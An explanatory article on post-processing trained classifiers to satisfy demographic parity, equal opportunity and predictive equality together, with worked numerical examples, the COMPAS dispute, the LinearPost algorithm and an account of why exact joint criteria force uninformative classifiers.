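# Post-processing a classifier to meet several group-fairness criteria at once, and what happens when no solution exists

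## What does post-processing change, and what do group-fairness criteria ask of it?

Post-processing is a way to make a trained classifier treat groups of people more equally. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants to accept and applicants to refuse. In most two-class classifiers, a trained model gives each case a score, and a decision rule turns the score into a yes or a no. Post-processing changes the decision rule and leaves the model as it is.

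A group-fairness criterion defines what "more equally" means. It is a statistical test that compares decisions across groups defined by an attribute such as race or sex. One criterion compares how often each group gets a yes, and another compares how often each group gets a yes that should have been a no. Several criteria are in common use, and a classifier can pass one while failing another badly. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) described the post-processing method that most later work extends or tries to outperform.

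Other fairness methods intervene earlier. Pre-processing alters the training data, for instance by reweighting examples, and in-processing builds a fairness constraint into the training objective. Both produce a new model. In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, Xian and Zhao (2024) argue that pre-processing the data does not guarantee that a model trained on them will be fair, and that constrained training needs specialised optimisation. Post-processing avoids both problems, but it needs a sample of cases with known outcomes and group membership to work out the new rule.

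Post-processing may be the only option for anyone who does not control the model. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, give the example of commercial language models whose owners keep the internal weights private. A customer who uses such a model to classify cases sees only the output words and, at best, their probabilities, and so cannot retrain it. The customer can still ask for equal treatment in the prompt, but Xian and colleagues consider the effect inconsistent, and when a prompt fails the customer can do little except try another. *CAFP* (2026) makes a similar argument about systems used in credit, health care and criminal justice. Its proposed method queries the closed model twice for each person, the second time with the protected attribute flipped, and averages the two predictions.

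In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained about 11,000 models and found that post-processing the most accurate one matched or beat every pre-processing and in-processing method they tried, at least on tabular data.

### From a score to four outcomes

A score is a number that rises with the model's estimate of the probability that a case's true label is positive. A positive label can be a desirable outcome, such as a borrower repaying, or an undesirable one, such as a defendant being arrested again. The usual decision rule selects everyone whose score is above a threshold, meaning that it gives them a positive decision.

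Once the true label is known, each person falls into one of four categories. A selected person is a true positive if their label is positive and a false positive if it is negative. A person who is not selected is a false negative if their label is positive and a true negative if it is negative.

Suppose there are two groups, A and B, with 1,000 people in each. In A, 500 people have a positive label, and in B, 300. The share of positives in a group is its base rate, written π, so π is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. A classifier makes these decisions:

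| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 150 |
| False negatives | 100 | 150 |
| False positives | 150 | 70 |
| True negatives | 350 | 630 |

It gets 1,530 of the 2,000 cases right, an accuracy of 0.765.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of a group's positives that the classifier selects: 400/500 = 0.8 in A and 150/300 = 0.5 in B. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of a group's negatives that it selects: 150/500 = 0.3 in A and 70/700 = 0.1 in B. The selection rate, s, is the share of the whole group that it selects. Since a fraction π of the group is positive and the remaining 1−π is negative,

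s = π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR.

This gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 for A and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22 for B.

TPR and FPR start from the truth and ask about the decision. Two other rates start from the decision and ask about the truth. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of true positives among the people selected, and the false omission rate (FOR) is the share of positives among the people not selected:

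PPV = π·TPR / s

FOR = π·(1−TPR) / (1−s)

In A, PPV is 0.40/0.55 = 0.727 and FOR is 0.10/0.45 = 0.222. In B, PPV is 0.15/0.22 = 0.682 and FOR is 0.15/0.78 = 0.192.

A group's base rate and its pair (FPR, TPR) together determine all the other rates. This pair is the group's operating point, here (0.3, 0.8) for A and (0.1, 0.5) for B. Post-processing a classifier means moving these points.

### Which operating points a fixed score can reach

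As the threshold drops from the top of the scale to the bottom, the classifier goes from selecting nobody to selecting everybody. On a graph with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis, the operating point moves from (0,0) to (1,1) along a path called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A perfect classifier would be at the top left corner, (0,1). Uninformative classifiers, whose decisions do not depend on the true label, lie on the diagonal, where TPR equals FPR.

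The score in the example has only three levels. In both groups, the top level contains 50% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, the middle level contains 30% of the positives and 20% of the negatives, and the bottom level contains everyone else. A threshold can therefore give a group only four pairs of false and true positive rates: (0,0), (0.1,0.5), (0.3,0.8) and (1,1).

Randomising lets a rule reach operating points between those of the fixed thresholds. If the rule selects everyone at the top level, nobody at the bottom, and each person at the middle level with probability p, its operating point is (0.1 + 0.2p, 0.5 + 0.3p). This point moves along the straight edge from (0.1, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.8) as p goes from 0 to 1. At p = 0.5 it is halfway, at (0.2, 0.65), which is equivalent to applying the higher threshold to a random half of the group and the lower threshold to the other half.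 Mixing in some decisions that ignore the score reaches points further inside, but each of them is less accurate than some point on the upper edge. Hardt and colleagues showed that mixtures of this kind reach every point in the convex hull of the curve, which is called the group's ROC hull. In the example, both groups have the same hull, a four-sided figure with the four threshold points as its corners.

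Randomising matters most where the groups' ROC curves differ. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) considers two curves that touch only at their ends. With one fixed threshold per group, the groups can share an operating point only if everyone or no one is selected. Randomisation can move the group with the better curve to a point inside its own hull that the other group can also reach. But two members of the same group with the same score may then get different decisions by chance. When the odds differ between groups, members of one group also cannot get the odds offered to the other.

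The classifier in the example put the groups where it did because accuracy is linear in the two rates. Accuracy within a group is π·TPR + (1−π)·(1−FPR), so the most accurate point of a hull is always at a corner (or, in a tie, along an edge).

| Corner (FPR, TPR) | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| (0.1, 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| (0.3, 0.8) | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.30 |

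The best choice is (0.3,0.8) for A and (0.1,0.5) for B. With groups of equal size, overall accuracy is the average of 0.75 and 0.78, or 0.765, as found above.

The decisions for the two groups differ at the middle level of the score. In A, that level contains 150 positives and 100 negatives, so 60 per cent of the people there are positive and selecting them is more accurate than rejecting them. In B, it contains 90 positives and 140 negatives, so 39 per cent are positive and rejecting them is more accurate. This difference need not be intended. If the model reports these percentages as its scores, a single threshold of 0.5 for everybody produces the decisions in the first table.

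### What each criterion equalises

Each criterion picks one of the rates, or two, and requires it to be equal across groups. Demographic parity asks for equal selection rates, equal opportunity for equal true positive rates, and predictive equality for equal false positive rates. Equalized odds is equal opportunity and predictive equality together, which means that both groups share one operating point. Predictive parity asks for equal positive predictive values and FOR parity for equal false omission rates. The most accurate classifier in the example meets none of them exactly:

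| Criterion | Rate compared | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | s | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Equal opportunity | TPR | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Predictive equality | FPR | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Predictive parity | PPV | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.045 |
| FOR parity | FOR | 0.222 | 0.192 | 0.030 |

Developers rarely require a gap of zero. They set a tolerance, δ, which is the largest gap allowed and can differ between criteria. With δ = 0.05 for every criterion, this classifier would pass on PPV and FOR and fail on the other three by a wide margin.

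The criteria also differ in algebraic form, which affects how hard they are to impose. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality are linear criteria. They compare weighted sums of TPR and FPR, with weights that depend only on the base rates. For instance, with base rates of 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B, the gap in selection rates is (0.5·TPR + 0.5·FPR) for A minus (0.3·TPR + 0.7·FPR) for B. Predictive parity and FOR parity are ratio criteria. They compare fractions whose denominators, s and 1−s, change with the decision rule. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) tabulates all of these measures in terms of TPR, FPR and π, and uses the term linear fractional for the ratio criteria. Ratio criteria can be undefined, since PPV has no value in a group where nobody is selected, and FOR has none where everybody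 is.

Each of the criteria can be disputed. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, raise two objections to demographic parity. A firm can satisfy it by picking qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, so long as the percentages match. It can also rule out a perfect classifier. In the example, a perfect classifier would select half of A and 30 per cent of B, a gap of 0.20. Equalized odds allows the perfect classifier, which has TPR 1 and FPR 0 in every group. But a classifier that refuses everyone also satisfies equalized odds, so meeting a criterion is not evidence that the decisions are good.

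### Rules that see the group and rules that do not

To apply different thresholds to A and B, the decision rule needs each person's group as an input. Xian and colleagues call this the attribute-aware setting. The example uses this setting, as do Hardt and colleagues, whose rule takes only a person's score and group. The developer needs the true labels only to choose the thresholds.

In the attribute-blind setting, group membership is unavailable when the rule is applied, perhaps because nobody collected it or because the law limits its use. Post-processing then has to rely on an estimate of membership. In Xian and Zhao's method, a second predictor estimates how likely each person is to belong to each group, and those estimates shift the person's score. Xian and colleagues get the estimates from the language model itself. To predict income, they prompt it for the likely income class and for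 the person's likely race given that class, then train a small classifier on the two sets of probabilities.

An attribute-blind rule differs from one that simply leaves the attribute out. Hardt and colleagues consider the latter ineffective because other features often reveal the group. Similarly, the single threshold of 0.5 in the example is the same for everyone but selects 55 per cent of one group and 22 per cent of the other.

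### The COMPAS dispute

A public argument in 2016 showed why people ask for several criteria at once. COMPAS, a tool sold by Northpointe, rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation published by the news organisation ProPublica on 23 May 2016, Angwin, Larson and colleagues argued that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

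The counts behind the article are in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters matched scores from 2013 and 2014 with later arrest records, treated any score above 4 as a rating of higher risk, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. A "positive decision" is now a burden, since it marks a person as dangerous. The counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants give these rates:

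| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Selection rate | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| TPR | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| FPR | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| PPV | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| FOR | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

ProPublica relied on error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants had a higher-risk rating, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants. Northpointe replied that the predictive values were similar, since people rated higher-risk were arrested again about equally often in both groups. It also argued that unequal error rates should be expected when the groups' scores are distributed differently. Both sides' calculations were correct. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom ProPublica interviewed for its reply, thought the same system might be unbiased from the sentencing judge's point of view and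 biased from the defendant's.

Even the participants mixed up the two kinds of rate. The same reply gave the share of "higher risk" Black defendants who were misclassified as 45 per cent, against 23 per cent for white defendants. Those figures are false positive rates, which are shares of the people who did not reoffend. Among the people rated higher risk, the share who did not reoffend was lower for Black defendants (37 per cent) than for white defendants (41 per cent).

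Northpointe also objected to ProPublica's threshold, saying that grouping medium scores with high ones had inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that the disparity grew when only high scores counted. Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that predictive parity held approximately for cut-offs of 4 and above, while error rates were unequal at every cut-off. She also proved that an imperfect classifier cannot have both exact predictive parity and equal error rates when base rates differ.

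Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people screened after 1 April 2014 who did not reoffend but kept those who did. This wrongly left 998 reoffenders in the data and raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Removing them does not change the false positive rate, which is computed only among people who did not reoffend, and hardly changes the false negative rate, but it does shift the base rates and predictive values. The evidence for unequal errors is therefore more reliable than the exact PPV and FOR values in the table. Cruz and Hardt left COMPAS out of their experiments because of data problems like this.

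Each criterion protects someone. A judge needs "higher risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant, which is predictive parity. A defendant who will not reoffend has an interest in predictive equality. Chouldechova finds demographic parity harder to defend in this setting but well suited to hiring and admissions, where a law or regulation may call for similar selection rates. An employer could easily face all of these claims over one classifier. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, complain that the conflict between definitions has pushed practitioners to choose a single criterion by their own judgement. They would rather let practitioners set a small tolerance for each criterion and look for a rule that keeps every gap within its tolerance.

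## How can one post-processing step meet demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality together?

The earliest method, from Hardt and colleagues, enforces equalized odds, which combines equal opportunity and predictive equality but leaves out demographic parity. Every group must have the same FPR and TPR, so the method picks the most accurate point that lies in every group's ROC hull. The two groups in the example have the same hull, so every point in it is a candidate. Accuracy at a shared point is 0.6 + 0.4·TPR − 0.6·FPR, which reaches its maximum of 0.74 along the edge from (FPR, TPR) = (0.1, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.8). Exact equalized odds lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

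The method also works for a developer who has only a classifier's yes-or-no decisions and no scores. A new rule then consists of four probabilities, the chance of a yes for each combination of old decision and group. Hardt and colleagues showed that choosing these probabilities is a linear program, a problem of maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum of variables while keeping other weighted sums within limits. Standard software solves such problems quickly and finds the true optimum. For the original decisions in the example, the best such rule randomly turns 30 per cent of A's yeses into noes and 12 per cent of B's noes into yeses. Both groups end up near (0.21, 0.56), with an accuracy of 0.698, compared with 0.74 when the three-level score is available.

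Most developers don't need exact equality, but for years that was what post-processing software delivered. Cruz and Hardt attribute this to the exact case having a simple search procedure, while the relaxed case takes more care and popular packages left it out. They wrote the relaxed case as a linear program and released it in a Python package, error-parity. The program gives each group its own operating point inside its own hull and keeps the difference between any two groups within the tolerance for both rates. In the example, a tolerance of 0.05 lets A sit slightly above B and raises accuracy from 0.74 to 0.744.

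Neither version controls selection rates. If both groups have a false positive rate of 0.1 and a true positive rate of 0.5, the classifier selects 30 per cent of A and 22 per cent of B, because A has more positives. This gap of 0.08 exceeds a demographic parity tolerance of 0.05, so a developer who wants to meet all three criteria has to impose demographic parity explicitly.

### All three criteria in one linear program

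Demographic parity fits into the same program because the selection rate, like accuracy, is linear in TPR and FPR, with weights that the decision rule cannot change. The full problem is then as follows.

The variables are FPR and TPR for each group, plus three numbers, q₁, q₂ and q₃, one per criterion. With P(g) for the share of all people who belong to group g, the objective is to maximise

Σ P(g) · [π·TPR + (1−π)·(1−FPR)], summed over the groups,

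while for every group

- the point (FPR, TPR) lies in the group's ROC hull,
- π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR is within δ₁/2 of q₁ (demographic parity),
- TPR is within δ₂/2 of q₂ (equal opportunity),
- FPR is within δ₃/2 of q₃ (predictive equality).

The hull condition is also linear, because a convex polygon can be described by linear inequalities. In the example, these are TPR ≤ 5·FPR, TPR ≤ 0.35 + 1.5·FPR, TPR ≤ 5/7 + (2/7)·FPR and TPR ≥ FPR. Randomising between thresholds makes the region convex. Without it, each group would have only four separate points, and a linear program could not choose among them.

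Xian and Zhao's program uses the numbers q₁, q₂ and q₃ to replace comparisons between pairs of groups. For each criterion, all gaps are at most δ exactly when every group's rate lies within δ/2 of some common value q. If every rate is that close to q, two groups can differ by at most δ/2 + δ/2. Conversely, if no gap exceeds δ, the midpoint between the highest and lowest rates is a suitable q. Because q is a variable in the program, nobody has to set the common rate in advance. With two groups this saves nothing, but with 40 groups it reduces the number of inequalities per criterion from 1,560 to 80.

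Papers do not all define tolerance the same way. Xian and Zhao compare groups with one another. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) compares each group with the whole population, so a tolerance of 0.05 lets two groups of equal size differ by up to 0.10 in their selection rates.

Demographic parity also depends on the groups' base rates, unlike the other two criteria. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) writes a group's selection rate as FPR + π·(TPR − FPR), where π is the base rate. When π changes, the selection rate changes even if the classifier's TPR and FPR stay the same. If a developer solves the program once and leaves the rule in place, demographic parity may later fail while equal opportunity still holds.

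### The example with all three tolerances at 0.05

The solution keeps A at (0.1, 0.5) and puts B slightly above it, at about (0.126, 0.539). To reach that point, about 13 per cent of B's members, chosen at random, face the laxer threshold, which admits the top and middle levels of the score, and the rest face the stricter one. The table compares this rule with the earlier ones. Each equalized-odds row shows one of several equally accurate solutions.

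| Rule | A (FPR, TPR) | B (FPR, TPR) | Accuracy | Gap in s | Gap in TPR | Gap in FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | (0.3, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.765 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exact equalized odds | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.740 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Equalized odds within 0.05 | (0.133, 0.55) | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.744 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.033 |
| All three within 0.05 | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.126, 0.539) | 0.737 | 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.026 |

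The two groups' selection rates are now 0.30 and 0.25. Only the demographic-parity limit is tight, so loosening the other two tolerances would not change the result. The equalized-odds rules, by contrast, leave selection rates 0.08 to 0.12 apart.

Results on real data can be just as uneven. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) imposed the criteria one at a time. On the Student dataset, a demographic-parity constraint cut one model's selection-rate gap by only 9 per cent, while an equalized-odds constraint cut its error-rate gap by 64 per cent. On a health survey, the pattern was reversed for another model, with cuts of 81 per cent in the selection-rate gap and 12 per cent in the error-rate gap. Reporting only one criterion would have made each case look like either a clear success or nearly a failure, depending on which one was chosen.

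The three-criterion rule mainly harms group A. All 250 people at A's middle level lose their positive decision, and 150 of them were true positives. In B, 30 people gain a positive decision, and about 12 of them are true positives. The gaps close mainly because A's true positive rate drops from 0.8 to 0.5, while B's rises by only 0.04.

The program does this because it counts every error equally. A different rule, with A at (0.183, 0.625) and B at (0.217, 0.675), also meets all three tolerances and makes only about two more mistakes among the 2,000 people. It selects about 404 people from A and 354 from B, instead of 300 and 250. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) allows an objective that gives false positives a weight c and false negatives a weight 1−c. Equal weights correspond to c = 0.5,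 and in the example, lowering c to 0.49 is enough to make the more generous rule optimal. A developer who accepts plain accuracy as the default therefore selects about 208 fewer people, perhaps without noticing that this was a choice.

Predictive parity and FOR parity get worse. PPV is now 0.833 in A and 0.647 in B, so the gap has grown from 0.045 to 0.19. FOR is now 0.357 in A and 0.184 in B, so the gap has grown from 0.03 to 0.17. The program does not constrain either rate, and the developer cannot add either parity criterion as a constraint of the same kind, because both are ratio criteria.

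### The form of the best rule

The program's solution is a pair of operating points, but a developer needs a rule for deciding individual cases. The developer can get one from the linear program's dual, a companion problem that assigns a multiplier to each constraint. The multiplier is the rate at which accuracy would increase if the constraint's tolerance were loosened slightly. It is zero for a constraint that is not tight.

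In the example, the Lagrange multiplier on the demographic-parity limit is 0.109, so raising that tolerance by 0.01 would raise accuracy by about 0.001. The multipliers for equal opportunity and predictive equality are zero.

These prices determine whom to select. Let η be a person's probability of having a positive label. Selecting the person is right with probability η and wrong with probability 1−η, so the expected gain in accuracy over refusing is proportional to 2η − 1. Selecting someone from A also pushes up A's selection rate, its TPR if the person turns out to be positive, and its FPR if not. With λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ for the prices of the three limits on how far A may exceed B, the rule is to select a member of A when

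2η − 1 > λ₁/P(A) + λ₂·η/[P(A)·π] + λ₃·(1−η)/[P(A)·(1−π)].

For B, the right-hand side uses B's own shares and has a minus sign, since selecting someone from B narrows those gaps. If B has the higher rate on some criterion, the multiplier for that criterion is negative. Both sides are linear in η, so even with all three criteria, the rule needs only two thresholds on the score, one per group.

With the example's Lagrange multipliers, the thresholds are 0.609 for A and 0.391 for B, instead of 0.5 for both. Everyone at A's middle level has η = 0.60, just below A's threshold, and everyone at B's middle level has η = 90/230 = 0.391, exactly at B's threshold. The thresholds also explain why the predictive gaps widened, since the rule rejects people in A with a 60 per cent chance of being positive and selects some in B with a 39 per cent chance.

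Zeng and colleagues call a disparity measure linear if it is a weighted sum of the classifier's decisions, with weights that may depend on the person's features and group. They proved that if the weights are also linear in η, the best rule is a separate threshold for each group. The gaps in selection rate, TPR and FPR all meet both conditions.

For a single criterion, finding the thresholds means searching over one number, t, because the gap shrinks steadily as t moves away from zero and the error rate grows. Equalized odds needs two numbers, and the proof separates seven cases according to which limits are tight. The lowest achievable error rate is a convex function of the tolerance, so each further reduction in a gap raises the error rate by at least as much per unit of gap as the one before. In the example, the increase is small. Under demographic parity alone, reducing the gap from 0.33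 to 0.08 lowers accuracy by 0.100 per unit of gap, and closing the rest lowers it by 0.109 per unit.

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, derive an equivalent rule by starting from the unconstrained decisions and choosing which to reverse. Each person's bias score is the effect that reversing their decision would have on the gap, divided by the model's confidence in the original decision. The best rule reverses the decisions with the highest scores. For demographic parity in the example, people at A's middle level score 10, those at B's middle level 9.2, those at A's top level 3.0 and those at B's bottom level 2.6. The three-criterion solution follows this order, reversing the decisions for everyone at A's middle level and then for 13 per cent of those at B's.

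Chen and colleagues' framework covers composite criteria, which require the largest of several gaps to stay below a tolerance δ. Each gap contributes a bias score, and the rule reverses a decision when a weighted sum of the scores exceeds 1. With more than one gap, no single ranking of people determines whose decisions to reverse at every tolerance. On synthetic data under equalized odds, some decisions reversed at a tolerance of 0.15 returned to their original values when the tolerance was tightened to 0.01.

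### LinearPost

Xian and Zhao's algorithm, LinearPost, turns this theory into a four-step procedure that also handles more than two classes. Its linear program solves for the common values q and the probability of giving each person in a sample each possible decision, rather than for operating points.

1. Train one model to predict the label and, where needed, another to predict group membership, both without fairness constraints.
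2. If the tolerances are tight, calibrate the group predictor on more labelled data, so that its probabilities match actual frequencies.
3. Solve the linear program on a sample of people and read the prices from its dual.
4. For each new person, add to the expected error of each decision a correction, namely the person's group-membership probabilities weighted by the prices. Then choose the decision with the lowest total.

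The third step needs no true labels, because the predictions from the first step stand in for them.

Groups here can depend on true labels as well as on membership in A or B. Equal opportunity compares selection rates between the members of A and B whose true label is positive, so the algorithm treats the positive members of A as a separate group. Nobody knows at decision time whether a person belongs to that group, but the model's estimate of η gives the probability. Groups may overlap, and the three criteria in the example need six of them (all members, positive members and negative members, for each of A and B). Combining criteria means adding constraints to the program. Predictive parity does not fit because it compares true labels among the people the classifier selects, and those people are not a fixed group.

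The dual values do not determine the decision for people whose scores fall exactly on the threshold. In the example, B's middle level falls there, and the dual values do not specify that 13 per cent of the people at that level should get a yes. LinearPost breaks such ties by adding a very small random number to each person's expected errors before it solves the linear program. People who had the same score then have slightly different ones, and the threshold falls among them at the right place.

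Xian and Zhao suggest that a developer who doesn't want chance to decide between people with identical features can switch off the noise and adjust the tolerance. This is restrictive with three score levels, because the only fixed thresholds, one per group, that meet all three tolerances of 0.05 in the example select everyone or no one. Scores with many levels offer many more possible thresholds. In an illustration by Cruz and Hardt, exact equalized odds required randomisation, but equalized odds within a tolerance of 0.05 did not.

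Chzhen and colleagues handle ties differently, by adding a smoothing term to the optimisation. Their program accepts any set of linear constraints, including caps on how often the classifier abstains and on how many decisions may differ from an older system's. They assume that some rule strictly satisfies every constraint. Refusing everyone is always such a rule for the three linear criteria when the tolerances are positive, but they warn that anyone who combines constraints must check that the combination is feasible.

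### When the rule cannot see the group

LinearPost's correction uses probabilities of group membership, so it also works in the attribute-blind setting. When the group is known, the probability is 1 for that group and 0 for the others, and the rule reduces to one threshold per group. When the group is unknown, each person gets their own threshold, which for demographic parity is the average of the group thresholds, weighted by the person's estimated probability of belonging to each group. If the thresholds were 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, someone with a 70 per cent chance of belonging to A would have a threshold of 0.54. Equal opportunity and predictive equality require estimating the joint probability of group and label.

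Zeng and colleagues derive the same kind of rule, and Chen and colleagues' bias scores also work without knowing a person's group at prediction time. All of these methods need group data to fit the rule.

How well this works depends on how much the features reveal about the group. Suppose the rule in the example uses only a person's score level (top, middle or bottom) and nothing that hints at the group. It must treat A and B alike at every level, so the groups share an operating point and equalized odds holds automatically. Selection rates still differ because the base rates do. The best rule that keeps them within 0.05 of each other selects a random 62.5 per cent of the top level and nobody else. Its accuracy is 0.688, compared with 0.737 when the rule also uses the group.

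Errors in the group estimates also weaken the guarantee. Xian and Zhao proved that an error of ε in the group predictor, suitably measured, can widen every gap by as much as ε. A developer who aims for a gap of 0.05 with a predictor whose error is 0.03 can guarantee only 0.08. They therefore recommend calibration when the tolerance is small.

### Several attributes at once

The criteria can be extended to several attributes, such as sex, race and age, in two ways. Independent fairness compares men with women, and separately compares racial groups. Intersectional fairness compares every combination, such as Black women with white men. Suppose that Black women, Black men, white women and white men each make up a quarter of the applicants, and an employer selects all the Black women, all the white men and nobody else. Independent demographic parity holds, because the selection rate is one half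 for each sex and each race, but intersectional demographic parity fails.

Yang, Huang and Chang (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, focus on intersectional fairness because enforcing it also controls independent fairness. They treat the combinations of sensitive attributes as values of a single attribute. The resulting rule has the familiar form, comparing a score with a threshold that shifts according to a weighted sum of group-membership probabilities. An appendix to the paper's 2025 version covers combined criteria, where each criterion adds its own set of weights. The difficulty is that there can be many groups. Three attributes with two, four and five values make 40 combinations, many with few members, and Xian and Zhao note that the count grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

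Yang and colleagues also allow tolerances stated as ratios, such as a requirement that a group's selection rate be at least 80 per cent of the overall rate. These constraints remain linear, because the condition is the same as requiring the group's rate minus 0.8 times the overall rate to be at least zero. Constraints on PPV cannot be made linear in this way, because PPV's denominator is the group's own selection rate and multiplying out leaves products of the variables.

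### Closed language models

LinearPost needs only predicted probabilities, so it can run on models whose owners reveal nothing else. Xian and colleagues tested this in 2025 on five datasets with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a closed model, and three models with public weights. They prompted each model for the probabilities of the label and the group. Because a language model's raw probabilities can be far off and sensitive to the prompt's wording, the researchers corrected these against a small labelled sample before passing them to LinearPost and two other fairness algorithms. OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely words at each step, so they assigned a very low value to any answer missing from the list.

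The method reduces each case to a few numbers. On Adult, a standard income dataset, it replaces the 97 original features with four numbers, one for each combination of sex and income class. With fewer than about 1,000 training examples, classifiers trained on these four numbers beat those trained on the original features or on the models' internal representations (a comparison possible only for the open models). With more data, the other approaches overtook it, because the four numbers leave out some useful information about each person.

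Xian and colleagues also tried leaving out the group predictions. This worsened results in nearly every case, as the theory implies, and two datasets help explain the exceptions. On COMPAS, the language model predicted race poorly, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.66 (chance is 0.5), so its predictions added little. On biographies labelled with 28 occupations, the occupation probabilities alone were already enough to predict sex with a balanced accuracy of 0.88.

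These experiments imposed demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality and equalized odds separately, although the same program would accept them together.

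## Why can criteria that are achievable separately have no joint solution?

With a tolerance of 0.05 on demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality, the best rule in the example has an accuracy of 0.737. With zero tolerance, the best rule rejects all 2,000 people, and its accuracy is 0.60 because 60 per cent of them have a negative label. Enforcing any one or two of the criteria exactly still allows a much more accurate rule.

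When base rates differ, some classifiers satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds exactly, but all of them are uninformative. Predictive parity and equalized odds usually have no exact joint solution. Allowing some gap between groups softens both conflicts.

### Demographic parity with equalized odds

Under equalized odds, the selection rates π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR of the two groups differ only through π. Subtracting B's rate from A's gives

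s_A − s_B = (π_A − π_B)(TPR − FPR).

Demographic parity requires the left side to be zero, so one of the two factors on the right must be zero. The first factor is 0.2 in the example, so TPR must equal FPR.

At the shared operating point (0.1, 0.5), the equation gives the gap of 0.08 found earlier. The group with the higher proportion of positives is still selected at a higher rate unless the decisions are independent of the true label.

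On the ROC graph, the operating points at which A has a selection rate of 0.3 form a line with a slope of −1, and the corresponding line for B has a slope of −7/3. The lines cross at (0.3, 0.3), which is on the diagonal. For any other shared selection rate, the two lines also cross on the diagonal.

On the diagonal, accuracy in the example is 0.6 − 0.2r, where r is the common selection rate. It is highest at r = 0, where everyone is refused. If most people had a positive label, accepting everyone would be most accurate.

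Xian and Zhao remark that, in general, only constant classifiers, which give everyone the same decision or the same chance of acceptance, satisfy exact demographic parity and exact equalized odds together. Strictly, a few other rules also qualify. Suppose a rule accepts everyone at the middle level of the score, a random fifth of those at the bottom level and nobody at the top. It selects 34 per cent of the positives and 34 per cent of the negatives in both groups, so it satisfies all three criteria but separates positives from negatives no better than a lottery with the same odds.

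Even very small differences in base rates can cause this collapse. In *FACT*, Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020) computed the best accuracy any classifier could reach under various sets of criteria. In one of their synthetic datasets they assigned people to groups at random, so the base rates differed only by chance. Requiring both equalized odds and demographic parity still lowered accuracy, as it did in a dataset with built-in bias. They took this as a sign of how conservative equalized odds is. A simpler explanation is that, by the equation above, a base-rate gap of 0.001 forces TPR = FPR just as a gap of 0.2 does.

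Informative rules return if the developer drops any one of the three criteria. Two groups have four rates between them, an FPR and a TPR each, and every criterion removes one degree of freedom. Two criteria leave two, which is enough to stay off the diagonal. For instance, both groups can have a TPR of 0.5 and a selection rate of 0.31 if the FPR is 0.12 in A and 0.229 in B. The accuracy of that rule is 0.69, and the best rules for each pair do slightly better:

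| Exact criteria | A (FPR, TPR) | B (FPR, TPR) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, equal opportunity | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.214, 0.5) | 0.70 |
| Demographic parity, predictive equality | (0.1, 0.34) | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.70 |
| Equal opportunity, predictive equality | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.74 |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.60 |

The rules in the first two rows reach demographic parity by making more errors in one group than the rule in the third row does. The first accepts 80 more people from B, all with negative labels, and the second rejects 80 more people from A, all with positive labels. Hardt and colleagues object that a firm can satisfy demographic parity by choosing badly in one group, and their objection applies here to the most accurate rule available.

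### What rules out the uninformative solutions too

Xian and Zhao prove that any constant classifier, such as one that refuses everyone, satisfies linear criteria even at a tolerance of zero. These criteria can therefore lack a joint solution only when a further requirement excludes the constant classifiers.

A minimum accuracy requirement can rule out a joint solution. In the example, no rule satisfies all three exact criteria with an accuracy above 0.60, and none satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity with an accuracy above 0.70.

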